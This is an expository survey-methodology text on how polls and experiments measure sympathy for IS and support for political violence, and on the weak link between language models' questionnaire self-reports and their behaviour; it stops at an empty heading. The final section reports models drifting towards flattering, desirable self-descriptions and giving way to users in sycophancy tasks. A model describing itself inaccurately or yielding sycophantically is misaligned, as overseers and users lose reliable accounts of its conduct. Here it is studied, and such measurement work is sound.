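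The regulator, IPSO (the Independent Press Standards Organisation), received more than 3,000 complaints and ruled against the Sun in 2016. It found that the coverage had confused sympathy for individuals with support for their actions, people travelling to Syria with people already fighting there, and individuals attracted by IS's ideology with the ideology itself. It called the coverage "significantly misleading" and ordered the paper to publish the ruling. IPSO accepted that the Sun was entitled to interpret the findings, but objected to how it had presented them.

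The polling company, Survation (2015), also rejected the Sun's interpretation and stressed that "sympathy with" is distinct from "support for". It had chosen the wording itself, so that the results could be compared with its earlier polls. In a poll for Sky News that March, 28% of Muslims and 14% of non-Muslims had expressed sympathy in answer to the same question. The share was therefore twice as high among Muslims, although one of the complaints against the Sun was that earlier polls had found similar levels in the two groups.

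That comparison also has problems. BRIN's *Attitudes to current issues affecting Islam* (2015) reports that Survation interviewed the Muslims by telephone and the non-Muslims online, and people may answer a sensitive question differently when they have to say it aloud. British Muslims are also younger on average than other Britons, and Survation found sympathy to be more common among young people in both groups, so age probably accounts for part of the gap. The 14% is still useful, because few people would take it to mean that one in seven non-Muslim Britons supported IS.

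### A broad question about violence in 2025

Ten years later, McCaffree and Saide (2025), in *Support for Political Violence Among Americans*, reported that about one in three younger American adults supported political violence. They asked 3,000 adults how strongly they agreed that "Violence is often necessary to create social change". Agreement was highest among respondents who called themselves very liberal, and 40% of respondents with a graduate or professional degree agreed. A second question, about damaging property during a protest, produced a similar pattern.

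The statement about violence does not specify an action, target, place or time, so by the compatibility principle, agreement with it should predict any particular act poorly. It is also ambiguous in a way that the word "sympathy" is not, because a person can agree with it purely as a claim about history. Someone who believes that slavery in the United States ended only through a war might agree and still oppose all political violence today. That reading could be more common among people with more education, but the data cannot show whether it is. McCaffree and Saide acknowledge that a survey can measure agreement with violent acts but not the acts themselves.

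Pear, in *Party affiliation, political ideology, views on democracy and society*, reports a larger 2022 survey of 8,620 American adults, with separate questions about whether political violence is justified and whether respondents were willing to engage in it. In the Republican groups, 35.3% to 49.5% of respondents thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 17 political objectives, compared with 24.7% to 26.7% in the Democratic groups. Fewer than 3% of respondents were very or completely willing to threaten, injure or kill someone for political purposes, and the parties did not differ significantly in this willingness.

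An analyst who had only the answers about justification might have concluded that Republicans were more ready for violence. Pear cautions that even the difference in those answers depends on which objectives were listed, and that anyone who accepted violence for just one of the 17 was counted as considering it justified. The answers about willingness are better evidence of readiness to act, but they are still self-reports.

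### Scales for activist and radical intentions

Moskalenko and McCauley designed a questionnaire to measure readiness to act directly. Respondents name a group that matters to them, which could be a nation, a religion or a cause, and then rate eight statements about what they would do for it. Four statements form the Activism Intention Scale, which covers legal and non-violent action:

- joining an organisation that fights for the group's political and legal rights
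- donating money to it
- volunteering for it
- travelling for an hour to attend a rally or protest

The other four form the Radicalism Intention Scale, which covers illegal or violent action:

- continuing to support such an organisation even if it sometimes breaks the law
- continuing to support it even if it sometimes resorts to violence
- taking part in a protest that might turn violent
- attacking police or security forces on seeing them beat members of the group

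Moskalenko and McCauley gave the scales to students in the United States and Ukraine and to a representative panel of American adults. The Ukrainian students answered once about their country and once about their political party. In the table, "activists" and "radicals" are people whose average answer on the relevant scale was clearly favourable. The corrected correlation is an estimate, based on Moskalenko and McCauley's reported reliabilities, of the correlation without noise.

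| Sample | Correlation between the scales | Corrected correlation | Activists who were also radicals | Radicals who were also activists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 US students | 0.42 | 0.50 | 17% | 94% |
| 146 Ukrainian students, country | 0.37 | 0.52 | 11% | 42% |
| The same students, party | 0.57 | 0.92 | 33% | 63% |
| 349 US adults | 0.39 | 0.45 | 16% | 73% |

Moskalenko and McCauley conclude that activism and radicalism are related but distinct. The corrected correlations support this in three of the four rows, where values of about 0.5 are low enough that many people could score high on one scale and low on the other. The exception is the Ukrainian students' answers about their party, where a corrected correlation of 0.92 means that the scales measured nearly the same thing. However, three-quarters of those students had named no party, so many may have been answering about a group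 they didn't belong to.

The last column is relevant to the Campbell paradigm, under which someone willing to do a hard act should usually be willing to do the easier ones too. The American samples fit this fairly well, but of the 12 Ukrainian students with radical intentions for their country, only five also had activist ones. This suggests that some people are drawn to confrontation but not to meetings and petitions, though 12 people is very few.

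The radicalism scale does not fully separate the levels either. Two of its four statements are about continuing to "support" an organisation, which could mean giving it money or just wishing it well. The statement about attacking the police describes defending people under attack, so someone who would never start a fight might agree with it.

### Checks against conduct

Moskalenko and McCauley asked the American adults about their past actions but did not follow anyone to see what they did next. Activist intentions correlated at 0.50 with reported past activism, but radical intentions correlated at only 0.22 with reported past radicalism. Radical intentions correlated about as strongly with reported past activism (0.23), so a high score on the radicalism scale did not single out people with a radical past. Only 26 people reported any radical act, which makes a high correlation hard to obtain.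 Both measures were self-reports, so shared exaggeration could have inflated the correlations.

*Two classes of political activists* (Pavlović, Moskalenko and McCauley, 2022), a later study, came closer to using an outside criterion. It sorted 530 students and 670 prisoners into types by their patterns of answers. Radicals made up 12% of the students and 20% of the prisoners, and radical prisoners were more likely than other prisoners to belong to a gang. This is some evidence that the answers are related to conduct. But people go to prison and join gangs mostly for reasons other than politics, and these people had done so before they filled in the questionnaire. The results may reflect a general readiness to break the law, and they do not show that the scales can predict political violence.

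### Separate pyramids for opinion and action

The distinction between the levels matters for counter-terrorism. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials often described radicalisation as a "conveyor belt" that carries people from grievance through extreme beliefs to violence. On that view, anyone with extreme beliefs is partway to an attack. *Understanding Political Radicalization* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2017) replaces the conveyor belt with two pyramids, in which each level has fewer people than the one below.

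People at the base of the opinion pyramid do not care about the cause. Sympathisers, one level up, believe in the cause but do not justify violence. People at the third level justify violence, and those at the top feel a personal moral duty to take it up. The action pyramid runs from people who do nothing, through activists who act legally and radicals who act illegally, to terrorists, whose illegal acts target civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and a high position in one does not imply a high position in the other.

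McCauley and Moskalenko base the separation on the observations that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them, and that many people take part in violence without holding radical ideas first. Some do so because they love someone who is already involved, or want revenge, status or an escape from their own problems. Action also depends on opportunity. Humam al-Balawi, who killed himself in an attack on a CIA base in Afghanistan, had written in support of jihad online for months but did nothing violent until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan.

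The 99% figure is an indirect estimate, made by comparing poll estimates of tens of thousands of people who justify violence with perhaps hundreds of known jihadists in the United States or Britain. Nobody followed the poll respondents, so the comparison cannot show whether those who justified violence were more likely to act than those who did not. Even if nearly all attackers came from the 5% who justify attacks, 99% of that 5% could still be harmless. The figure is therefore good evidence that an opinion seldom leads to an attack, but only weak evidence of how much opinions affect the risk of one.

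The opinion pyramid can also reintroduce the problem it is meant to solve. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate the number of sympathisers from polls in which over half of American and British Muslims agreed that the war on terrorism was a war on Islam, but a person can believe that without sympathising with the jihadist cause. They also cite their own intention scales as support for separating activists from radicals in the action pyramid, although those scales record only what people say they would do.

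### The case for asking broad questions

Broad questions are still useful for tracking change. A pollster who repeats the same question in the same way can detect a shift in opinion even if she is unsure what each yes means. For Survation, the most pertinent new finding from its November question about sympathy was the fall in sympathy among Muslims since March, from 28% to about 19%. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to sampling chance.

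It is harder to establish what had changed. In population A above, if half the sympathisers lost interest, the share answering yes would fall from 20.2% to 14.2%, while the share who would act stayed at 2%. People may also become more or less willing to say yes without changing their views, and in November 2015, just after the Paris attacks, some may not have wanted to admit any sympathy.

American polls have the same problem. The Public Religion Research Institute has asked 15 times since March 2021 whether "patriots" may have to resort to violence to save the country. PolitiFact's *Are Democrats growing more accepting of political violence?* reports that the share who completely disagreed fell from 57% in December 2022 to 41% in December 2025. Most of that shift was to "mostly disagree", so people do reject violence less firmly than before, but this is little evidence that more of them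 are prepared to commit it.

A trend is easier to interpret when a survey asks about both support and willingness to act. Dolan (2026), in *Support for political violence drops across the board*, describes a survey in which both support for political violence and willingness to do physical harm fell before the 2026 midterm elections. If only support had fallen, the change might have been confined to people who would never have acted.

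Sympathy can also matter in its own right. Moskalenko and McCauley argue that people who use violence depend on a much larger group of sympathisers and supporters for money, recruits and a hearing, and that armed groups die out when they lose that base. Their example is the Armenian Secret Army for the Liberation of Armenia, which gave up quickly once it lost support. *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism* (McCauley and Moskalenko, 2026) adds that what people believe about public opinion can encourage or discourage violence. On this argument, population A is not clearly safer than B. It has fewer would-be actors, but sympathisers make up 30% of its population, compared with 12% of B's.

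A question about sympathy does not measure how many sympathisers would give active support, such as hiding a fugitive or paying for weapons. A pollster could ask about such help directly, but honest answers may be hard to get. In some countries, Moskalenko and McCauley avoided asking even about past radical acts, because people there might worry about the researchers' motives and not tell the truth.

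## Survey experiments on support for political violence

By 2021, surveys had reported that as many as 44% of Americans would endorse political violence in some hypothetical situation. Many of the published figures came from one question, devised by the political scientists Nathan Kalmoe and Lilliana Mason. It asks how justified respondents feel it is for their own party "to use violence in advancing their political goals these days". The five answers run from "not at all" to "a great deal", and analysts counted every answer except "not at all" as support.

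In *Current research overstates American support for political violence*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) concluded that survey estimates of this support were several times too high because the question left respondents to decide what "violence" meant and some respondents picked an answer without thinking. They tested both explanations with survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign respondents to different versions of a questionnaire. If the groups' answers differ more than chance would explain, the difference must come from the versions.

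### Four experiments on specific acts

The four experiments had 4,904 respondents in total, all Democrats, Republicans or people who leaned towards either party. Westwood and colleagues began in January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol. About 1,000 people read one of two news stories based on real events. In one, a Democrat drove into a group of Republicans who were registering voters in Florida. In the other, a Republican drove through Democratic protesters in Oregon. Some randomly chosen respondents saw a version that left out the politics.

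In April, about 1,000 more people read an invented story about a murder in Iowa in which the gunman had either a partisan motive or none. In November, 1,863 people from a different survey panel read the partisan version.

After each story, respondents said whether the suspect was justified (yes or no), whether they supported or opposed what he did (on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint), and whether he should face criminal charges (yes or no). They also had to name the state where the event took place, which appeared in both the headline and the text. Westwood and colleagues called those who got it wrong "disengaged", a group that made up 31% of respondents in the driving experiment and 19% in each of the shooting experiments. The table gives the results for the stories with a political motive.

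| Experiment | Justified: everyone | Justified: engaged | Justified: disengaged | Should face charges: engaged | Should face charges: disengaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, January | 21.1% | 12.1% | 37.9% | 92.7% | 79.9% |
| Shooting, April | 10.0% | 4.4% | 33.8% | 99.3% | 86.8% |
| Shooting, November | 10.1% | 5.9% | 28.3% | 97.3% | 85.5% |

Fewer respondents endorsed the violence when they could choose a neutral midpoint. In November, 2.9% of engaged respondents supported the gunman, compared with 26.1% of disengaged ones. Westwood and colleagues' median estimate was also 2.9%, while the median of the earlier estimates was 18.5%.

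The political motive made little difference in the driving experiment, where 20.6% of respondents thought the driver was justified even when the story left out the politics. Much apparent support for political violence may therefore be tolerance of violence in general. Westwood and colleagues recommend that surveys always include a non-political comparison.

The fourth experiment varied the seriousness of a crime, from protesting without a permit to murder. About 1,000 people read that a court had convicted a man of committing the crime against a member of the opposing party, and then suggested a sentence. About 20 to 25% chose community service, the lightest option, for an assault in which he had thrown rocks and injured someone. Among engaged respondents, the share fell to 3.8% for arson and 2.6% for murder. Disengaged and engaged respondents gave similar answers in this experiment, which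 suggests that people guess less when a question is concrete.

The November data show roughly how much each problem contributed. Respondents had also answered Kalmoe and Mason's question, this time on a scale with a neutral midpoint. Support for violence was 23% among all respondents and 19% among the engaged, so leaving out the disengaged lowered it by only four percentage points. When asked about a particular murder, only 2.9% of the same engaged respondents expressed support, so the wording mattered far more than inattention. But murder is much more serious than what many respondents probably had in mind when answering Kalmoe and Mason's question, and someone who rejects murder may still approve of throwing rocks.

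A later survey, *Uncommon and nonpartisan*, also named specific acts and found similarly low support: 3% for assault, 2.4% for arson, 1.9% for assault with a deadly weapon and 1.7% for murder.

### Why rare attitudes suffer most

Suppose a share d of respondents answer a yes/no question at random, and a share p of the others truly support the act. Half of the random answers will be yes, so

observed support = (1 − d)p + d/2

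If true support is 2% and 20% of respondents answer at random, observed support is 0.8 × 2% + 10%, or 11.6%. Random answers account for 10 of those 11.6 points. With the same 20% answering at random, the error is very different for more common attitudes:

| True support | Observed support | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.6% | +9.6 |
| 20% | 26% | +6 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 74% | −6 |

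The error is d × (½ − p). When half the population supports something, as many supporters say no by accident as opponents say yes, so the mistakes cancel out. When hardly anyone supports it, nearly all the mistakes are opponents saying yes, which raises measured support.

The answer options also affect measured support. If four answers out of five count as support, a random answer has an 80% chance of counting. In the driving experiment, 31% of respondents failed the check. If that many answered such a question at random, measured support would be 24.8% even if nobody supported violence. A neutral midpoint reduces this error because disengaged respondents choose it more than any other answer, and it does not count as support.

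A pollster could solve the formula for p, the true figure, but the result depends heavily on d, the share of respondents who guessed. If she observes 11.6% and thinks that 20% guessed, she gets a true figure of 2%. If she thinks 15% guessed, she gets 4.8%, and if she thinks 23% did, she gets about 0.1%.

Westwood and colleagues instead calculated the range of possible answers. In November, 81% of respondents were engaged, and about 2.9% of them supported the gunman, which contributes 2.3 points to the total. If none of the disengaged truly supported him, the total is 2.3%, and if all of them did, it is about 21%. Assuming that at most 20% of the disengaged did, it is no more than about 6%. With sampling error included, their range under that assumption is 0.94% to 6.86%. In UC Santa Barbara's *A Threat Reconsidered*, Clayton Nall, one of the researchers, put real support at "probably closer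 to 7%", near the top of that range and more than twice the median of 2.9%.

Small errors can add up when a questionnaire asks about many situations. *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025* reports that 26.2% of respondents in 2024 considered violence usually or always justifiable for at least one of 17 political objectives. If every respondent had an independent 1% chance of choosing such an answer by mistake on each item, about 16% would do so at least once. In practice, the same careless people probably make most of the mistakes, which would lower the 16% figure. But when true support is rare, errors can still only raise the share of respondents who appear to support violence for at least one objective.

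### Correlations, comparisons and trends

Random answers can also create correlations, because a respondent who is careless with one question is likely to be careless with others. Westwood and colleagues illustrate this with an invented population in which 15% of people with some trait support violence, compared with 5% of people without it. They then add disengaged respondents, who make up a fifth of the sample and have an 80% chance of reporting the trait and an 80% chance of endorsing violence. The gap in support for violence between people who report the trait and people who don't rises from 10 percentage points to about 22.

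Aggressive personality also predicted support for violence less strongly among engaged respondents and when the question described a specific act. With Kalmoe and Mason's question and all respondents, support was 82 percentage points higher among the most aggressive people than among the least aggressive. The gap was 67 points among engaged respondents and 20 points with a question about a specific act.

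Careless answers should raise the average in every randomly assigned group by about the same amount, so they distort differences between groups much less than the overall level of support. Experiments of this kind still use Kalmoe and Mason's question. For instance, *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) includes it as one of four 0-to-100 scales measuring support for violence.

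Trends are safer too, provided that the share of careless respondents stays the same. *Why most polls overstate support for political violence* (Morris, 2025) cites a poll in which the share of Americans who agreed that violence might be needed to get the country back on track rose from 20% to 30% in 18 months. If true support had been 2% throughout, the share answering at random would have had to rise from about 38% to 58%. That is hard to believe, so the increase probably reflects a real change in how people answered.

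### The dispute with Kalmoe and Mason

In *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence*, Kalmoe and Mason replied that they did not hold the position their critics attacked. Their book contained about two dozen questions, both general and specific, and most of the book dealt with how wording and context change the answers. Violent responses ranged from the 1% of people who reported having been physically aggressive over politics to the 80% who endorsed the violence of the American Revolution. Kalmoe and Mason had also asked respondents what they meant by "violence".

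They also objected to the attention check. It was a question about the state, a trivial detail in a passage of about 100 words, and Westwood and colleagues had themselves mislabelled states in their paper's appendix. Aggressive people are more likely to miss such details and more likely to endorse violence, so excluding everyone who fails the check removes some people who sincerely support violence.

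In *Reply to Kalmoe and Mason*, Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues answered that their range of possible values did not exclude anyone. They said their results held with other attention checks, and that independent researchers had found the same two biases using a different check and different questions. They also argued that Kalmoe and Mason's follow-up questions supported their own case, because people who endorsed "violence" had meant anything from property crime to physical assault, and some had not been thinking of violence at all.

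The table of results allows a rough test of the part of this dispute that concerns measurement. Suppose that disengaged respondents either guessed or held the same views as engaged respondents. The share who guessed would then be between 51% and 68%, depending on the experiment, based on the figures for "justified", but only 25% to 30% based on those for criminal charges. Westwood and colleagues can explain the difference, because they expected less guessing on the simpler question about charges. But it would also arise if disengaged people really were more likely to find the violence justified, as Kalmoe and Mason suggest. Asking the same people again later would help to decide between these explanations, since sincere supporters should repeat their answers more consistently than guessers.

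The rest of the dispute is about what should count as support, which better data cannot settle. For example, researchers could disagree about whether to count someone who thinks violence is "a little" justified, or who approves of an 18th-century revolution. Asking whether an act was "justified" also measures something different from asking whether the person "should face charges". Among engaged respondents in the driving experiment, 12.1% thought the driver was justified but only 7.3% did not want him charged, so at least 4.8% thought he was justified but should still be charged.

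The best definition depends on what the figure is for. Police who want to know how many people would approve of a political murder need a question about murder, but a city preparing for a demonstration may care more about rock-throwing. The Polarization Research Lab, to which Westwood belongs, points out that the experiments paid little attention to organised violence such as riots and coups. Low support for a lone gunman is weak evidence of how many people would support a riot or a coup.

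### Asking respondents what they meant

Westwood and colleagues dealt with ambiguity by describing a particular act, while Ryan Kennedy, a political scientist at Ohio State University, kept the broad questions and asked people to explain their answers. *Maybe we're not so keen on political violence* (Kennedy, 2025) describes two online surveys from September 2025, shortly after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk. After each question, an AI interviewer asked what the respondent thought the words meant, why they had chosen their answer and what situation they had in mind. The language model GPT-4.1 then sorted the replies into categories, and Kennedy read the interviews to check its work.

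The first survey had 520 respondents and the second had 502.

| Question | Group | Favourable answers | What people meant, according to the interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is force justified to remove President Trump from office? | Democrats | 33% | 8% meant illegal violence over what he had done so far |
| Is using the military justified to stop protests against his agenda? | Republicans | 29% | 2.6% meant non-violent protests |
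| Is violence ever justified to achieve political goals? | Everyone | 14.5% | 3% were thinking of the United States today |

*Support for Violence in the U.S.* (2025) reports that 57% of the Democrats who agreed that force was justified had been thinking of legal means such as impeachment. Others imagined a future in which Trump refused to leave office. In Kennedy's second report, people who said violence could sometimes be justified gave examples such as the American Revolution and the French Resistance, and 86% of them described violence as a last resort.

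These interviews are good evidence that many people did not mean what journalists took them to mean, but weaker evidence of how many people do support violence. The final column shows how Kennedy classified what people said in the interviews, and his reports do not mention asking the original questions again. He reclassified only people who had given the favourable answer, so the figures could only go down, and anyone who had said no but would have approved of some violent act was not counted. The 8% represents only 17 people, and even if the sample had been perfectly random, the true figure could be anywhere from about 5% to 13%. Kennedy describes the work as preliminary, and other researchers had not reviewed it.

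The interview may also change what people think. Austin, Hohe, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) tested this in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, asking 2,243 people about immigration and tariffs. Some respondents answered a question, discussed it with an AI interviewer and answered it again later in the survey. The share who changed their answer was 13 percentage points higher on immigration and 8 points higher on tariffs than among people who had no follow-up.

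Their answers also became slightly more extreme, by 0.064 and 0.045 points on a scale where the largest possible shift was 3. A single fixed question, "Why do you hold this position on this issue?", produced shifts of 0.057 and 0.024, although these could be due to chance. Having to give reasons may therefore matter more than having an AI ask for them.

IDEA's *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), a summary from an Ohio State research institute, presents this polarisation as a finding about political violence. The experiment that measured it included no questions about violence, so the effect on Kennedy's results is unknown. Someone who had angrily agreed that force was justified might settle on impeachment when asked to describe a situation. The interview would then have recorded a more considered opinion instead of what the person originally meant.

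### List experiments

That person might also have chosen impeachment because it was safer to admit. People who support violence have an obvious reason to hide it, so researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how many there are without asking anyone to say so.

Suppose a pollster randomly splits 2,000 people into two equal groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle", and each person says how many are true of them but not which ones. The other group sees the same four statements plus "I would take part in a violent protest". If the first group averages 2.00 and the second 2.05, the pollster estimates that 5% would take part, because the added statement is the only difference between the lists. Nobody can tell whether a person who answered "three" is one of them.

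The list experiment is less precise than a direct question because the harmless statements add a lot of random variation. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1 in each group of 1,000 people, the standard error of the difference is √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or 4.5 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is almost 9 points either way, so an estimate of 5% is compatible with no support. A direct question to the same 2,000 people would have a standard error of about 0.5 points. To match that, the list experiment would need roughly 84 times as many people, or about 168,000.

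The method also works only if the extra statement doesn't change how people count the others and respondents give an honest total. Anyone who answers "five" reveals that the extra statement is true of them, so pollsters choose harmless statements that are seldom all true of the same person.

A list experiment does not protect against random answers either. Respondents who pick a number at random from 0 to 4 average 2, while those who pick from 0 to 5 average 2.5. If a share d of each group answers this way, they add d/2 to the estimate, the same error as in the yes/no formula. Adding a fifth statement that is false for everybody to the shorter list removes this error, because both groups then choose from the same range.

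### Concealment and inflation together

Random answering is only one of the errors that inflate estimates of support. Some respondents tend to agree with any survey statement, and others give outrageous answers for fun or say what sounds loyal to their party. Kennedy cites an estimate that 4% to 7% of people in online surveys are "bogus respondents", as large a share as many estimates of support for violence. Westwood and colleagues tried to identify jokers and party loyalists in their November experiment. Both groups endorsed violence more often, but they made up only 2.7% and 3.6% of the sample, and removing them hardly changed the average.

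Concealment works in the opposite direction. If a share h of true supporters deny it, and everyone who guesses still does so at random, the formula becomes

observed support = (1 − d)(1 − h)p + d/2

If 20% of respondents guess, true support is 4%, and half the supporters hide their views, observed support is 11.6%. True support of 2% with no concealment would give the same figure, so observed support alone cannot show which is correct. The two errors can also nearly cancel by chance. If only 4% of respondents guess and half the supporters hide their views, true support of 4% appears as 3.9%.

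The lowest estimate is not necessarily the most accurate. A precise question about murder leaves less room for misunderstanding, but it may also make supporters more cautious about admitting their views. Kennedy accepts that people may be less candid when a question is direct, and suggests this may be why other pollsters used the milder word "force".

Westwood and colleagues checked whether people were hiding support for violence by using the Marlowe–Crowne scale, a questionnaire that measures how strongly people want to appear virtuous. People with high scores did not report less support. This is some evidence against widespread concealment, but the scale measures a general wish for approval, and people may hide violent opinions because they fear the police, even if they care little about approval.

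### Answers and incidents

Even a perfectly honest answer to the question about the gunman measures only approval of his act.

Westwood and colleagues contrast the high estimates in earlier surveys with how rarely political violence happens, citing 48 incidents among about 1.2 million violent crimes in the United States in 2019. This comparison does little to show which estimate is right, because hardly any supporters would have acted under either one. Among roughly 260 million American adults, the higher estimate of 18.5% is about 48 million supporters, or one million for each incident. The lower estimate of 2.9% is about 7.5 million supporters, or 160,000 for each incident.

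Incident counts also depend on more than attitudes. An attacker needs a weapon and a target within reach, and the police may stop him first. Attacks could therefore increase during a crowded election campaign without any rise in support, and better policing could prevent some even as support grew. Officials have to decide which crimes were political, which can be hard when, for example, a driver who hits protesters never explains why.

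## Personality and value questionnaires against model behaviour

Researchers can remove most of the random variation in a language model's answers by asking the same question dozens of times and averaging the results. The averages are often very stable and differ from model to model, so many researchers have given models personality questionnaires written for people and treated the scores as measures of character. Several studies have compared these scores with what the same models do in other tasks and mostly found little connection.

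### How a model takes a questionnaire

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) gave models statements such as "I provide more context and background than the user explicitly asked for", each in a fresh session. The model had to rate how well the statement described its typical behaviour, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and reply with only a number. Contreras repeated this 30 times at a temperature of 1 and averaged the ratings.

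Seven of the models also gave access to the probability of each number, P(k), which allows an exact calculation:

expected score = Σ k × P(k), for k from 1 to 5

A model with a 70% chance of answering 4 and a 30% chance of answering 5 has an expected score of 4.3. Averages over 30 repetitions had a correlation of 0.999 with these expected scores, so very little random error remained in the averages.

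### Errors that averaging leaves in

Repeating a question does not remove an error that affects every answer the same way, such as the error that the order of the options can cause. Contreras cites work by Gupta and colleagues in which superficial changes, such as reversing the answer scale or rewording the prompt, could give the same model a nearly opposite profile. In a study by Xie and colleagues, translating a statement shifted scores by 5 to 20%.

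Models also tend to agree with statements regardless of their content. If a model's answers are all half a point too high, its extraversion score rises by half a point on "is talkative" but falls by half a point on "tends to be quiet", which researchers score in reverse by subtracting the answer from 6. The errors cancel only if the questionnaire has equal numbers of both kinds of statement. In 2023, Dorner and colleagues found agreement bias of up to 1.5 points. In Contreras's data, the two kinds of extraversion statement gave scores 0.635 points apart, and the reliability of the full extraversion scale was only 0.17.

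Developers train chatbots to be helpful and polite, and chatbots' answers to questionnaires often lean towards what sounds good. Salecha and colleagues (2024) found that as a model answered more personality questions in a row, its scores moved towards the desirable end by up to 1.2 standard deviations. The effect was larger in more capable models.

An answer can lean this way only if the wording reveals what the question is about. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested whether models could tell which trait or value a text was meant to measure. They scored the models from 0 to 1, counting both missed matches and false ones. Average scores were between 0.69 and 0.83 for statements from standard questionnaires, but 0.09 for replies to everyday questions that expressed the same traits and values.

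The researchers then rewrote 84 statements to make it less obvious what they measured. For example, "is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The trait a statement belonged to explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers to the original personality questionnaire, but 24% in the rewritten one. For values, the figure fell from 53% to 43%, which could be due to chance. Part of the consistency in personality scores therefore seems to come from obvious wording, although the rewritten statements may also be poorer measures of the traits.

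Training appears to increase this consistency. Song and colleagues compared four models before and after they were trained to follow instructions. The share of variation explained by the value in question rose from 42% to 61% with the original statements, but stayed at about 45% with the rewritten ones.

### Personality scores and psychological tasks

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared models' questionnaire scores with their behaviour in tasks that psychologists use to study people. One questionnaire measured the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and low mood). Another measured self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals.

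Han and colleagues gave the questionnaires to 18 models. Six were base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and six were the trained versions of the same models. Trained models had higher scores for openness and agreeableness, lower scores for neuroticism, and less variation between repetitions. The behavioural tests used these six trained models and six larger ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. There were four tasks:

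- **Risk-taking:** the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earned points and bad ones lost them.
- **Stereotyping:** the model matched names typical of different social groups with pleasant or unpleasant words.
- **Honesty:** the model answered factual questions, some about invented things, and rated its confidence twice. This gave two measures: whether its confidence matched its accuracy, and whether the two ratings agreed.
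- **Sycophancy:** the model answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion.

Each model did every task under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and repetition. Han and colleagues then tested whether its behaviour varied with its trait scores in the direction found in people. About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

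Chance alone would make about 5% of such links significant, so questionnaire answers and behaviour do seem to be related in some cases. Even a link in the "wrong" direction could be useful. If a model always gave way to users more often when its agreeableness score was low, a developer could use the score as a warning, though it would not mean what agreeableness means in a person. The links Han and colleagues found were too inconsistent for this, because their direction differed between traits, tasks and models.

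Larger models did somewhat better. The share of links that ran in the same direction as in people was 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for Qwen3 235B, but only Qwen3's share was clearly above 50%. With 12 models, there is about a 25% chance that at least one would be that far above 50% by chance alone. None of the models used step-by-step reasoning, and newer models have since replaced them all.

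### Value scores and likely replies

Song and colleagues used questions closer to everyday chatbot use than a card game is. People had put these 104 questions to chatbots, online forums or an advice column, and each had five possible replies. In earlier work, 681 people had filled in questionnaires and rated how close each reply was to their own thinking. A reply counted as expressing a value, such as tradition or benevolence, if people who held that value more strongly tended to identify more with the reply.

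Song and colleagues calculated how likely each of eight open models was to produce each reply. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

log P(reply) = Σ log P(token, given the question and the reply so far)

They averaged these logarithms over the replies that expressed each value or trait to get a ranking for each model. They then calculated the rank correlation between this ranking and those from a long and a short questionnaire.

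| What was ranked | Long and short questionnaire | Long questionnaire and replies | Short questionnaire and replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten values | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Five personality traits | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

The two questionnaires agreed far better with each other than either did with the replies. Some of that agreement is expected, because the short personality questionnaire is an abridged version of the long one. Results for single models mean little, since the correlation between two unrelated rankings of five traits has a standard deviation of 0.5. The averages over eight models are more informative, with a standard deviation by chance of at least 0.12 for values and 0.18 for traits. The table therefore suggests a weak link between questionnaire answers and replies for values, and possibly none for traits.

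Song and colleagues found that people's questionnaire answers predicted which replies they identified with, which is evidence against the explanation that the low figures arise because questionnaires and everyday replies measure different things. But a model can also assign a reply low probability because it is long or oddly phrased, whatever values it expresses. The gap between the figures remained when Song and colleagues adjusted for length, but that adjustment does not account for odd phrasing. The method also measures how likely a model is to give prepared replies, which may differ from what it would write freely.

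### What a persona changes

Users and developers often tell a model to adopt a persona. Han and colleagues built personas from words associated with a trait and tested whether they could detect a persona from the model's questionnaire answers or from its behaviour. For an agreeable persona, a rise of one standard deviation in the agreeableness score multiplied the odds that the persona was present by about 50. The same rise in sycophantic behaviour multiplied them by only 1.03.

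The questionnaire result is unsurprising, because a model that has just been told it is agreeable need only repeat this. The effect on behaviour varied with how the researchers wrote the persona, and in at least one version it was statistically significant but small. A persona of strong self-regulation had no detectable effect on risk-taking. The summary of *The Personality Illusion* for the 2026 ICML conference therefore describes a "much weaker effect" on what models do, rather than no effect.

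Song and colleagues found a similar result with demographic personas, such as an elderly person or someone on the political left. They compared how each persona changed a model's values with real differences between groups in the European Social Survey. Their measure is 1 if the two patterns match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. It averaged 0.60 for the long values questionnaire and −0.03 for the replies. Relative to the spread of values in each profile, the questionnaire changes were more than three times as large as the human differences, so the personas exaggerated how the groups differ.

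The European Social Survey is itself a questionnaire, so this test is easier for a model's questionnaire answers than for its replies to everyday questions. Nobody measured how differently young and old people reply to those same everyday questions. The result is still a warning to researchers who use models in place of survey respondents, because a model told to be 25 may reproduce young people's survey answers without replying to other questions as they would.

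### Bias in answers and in choices

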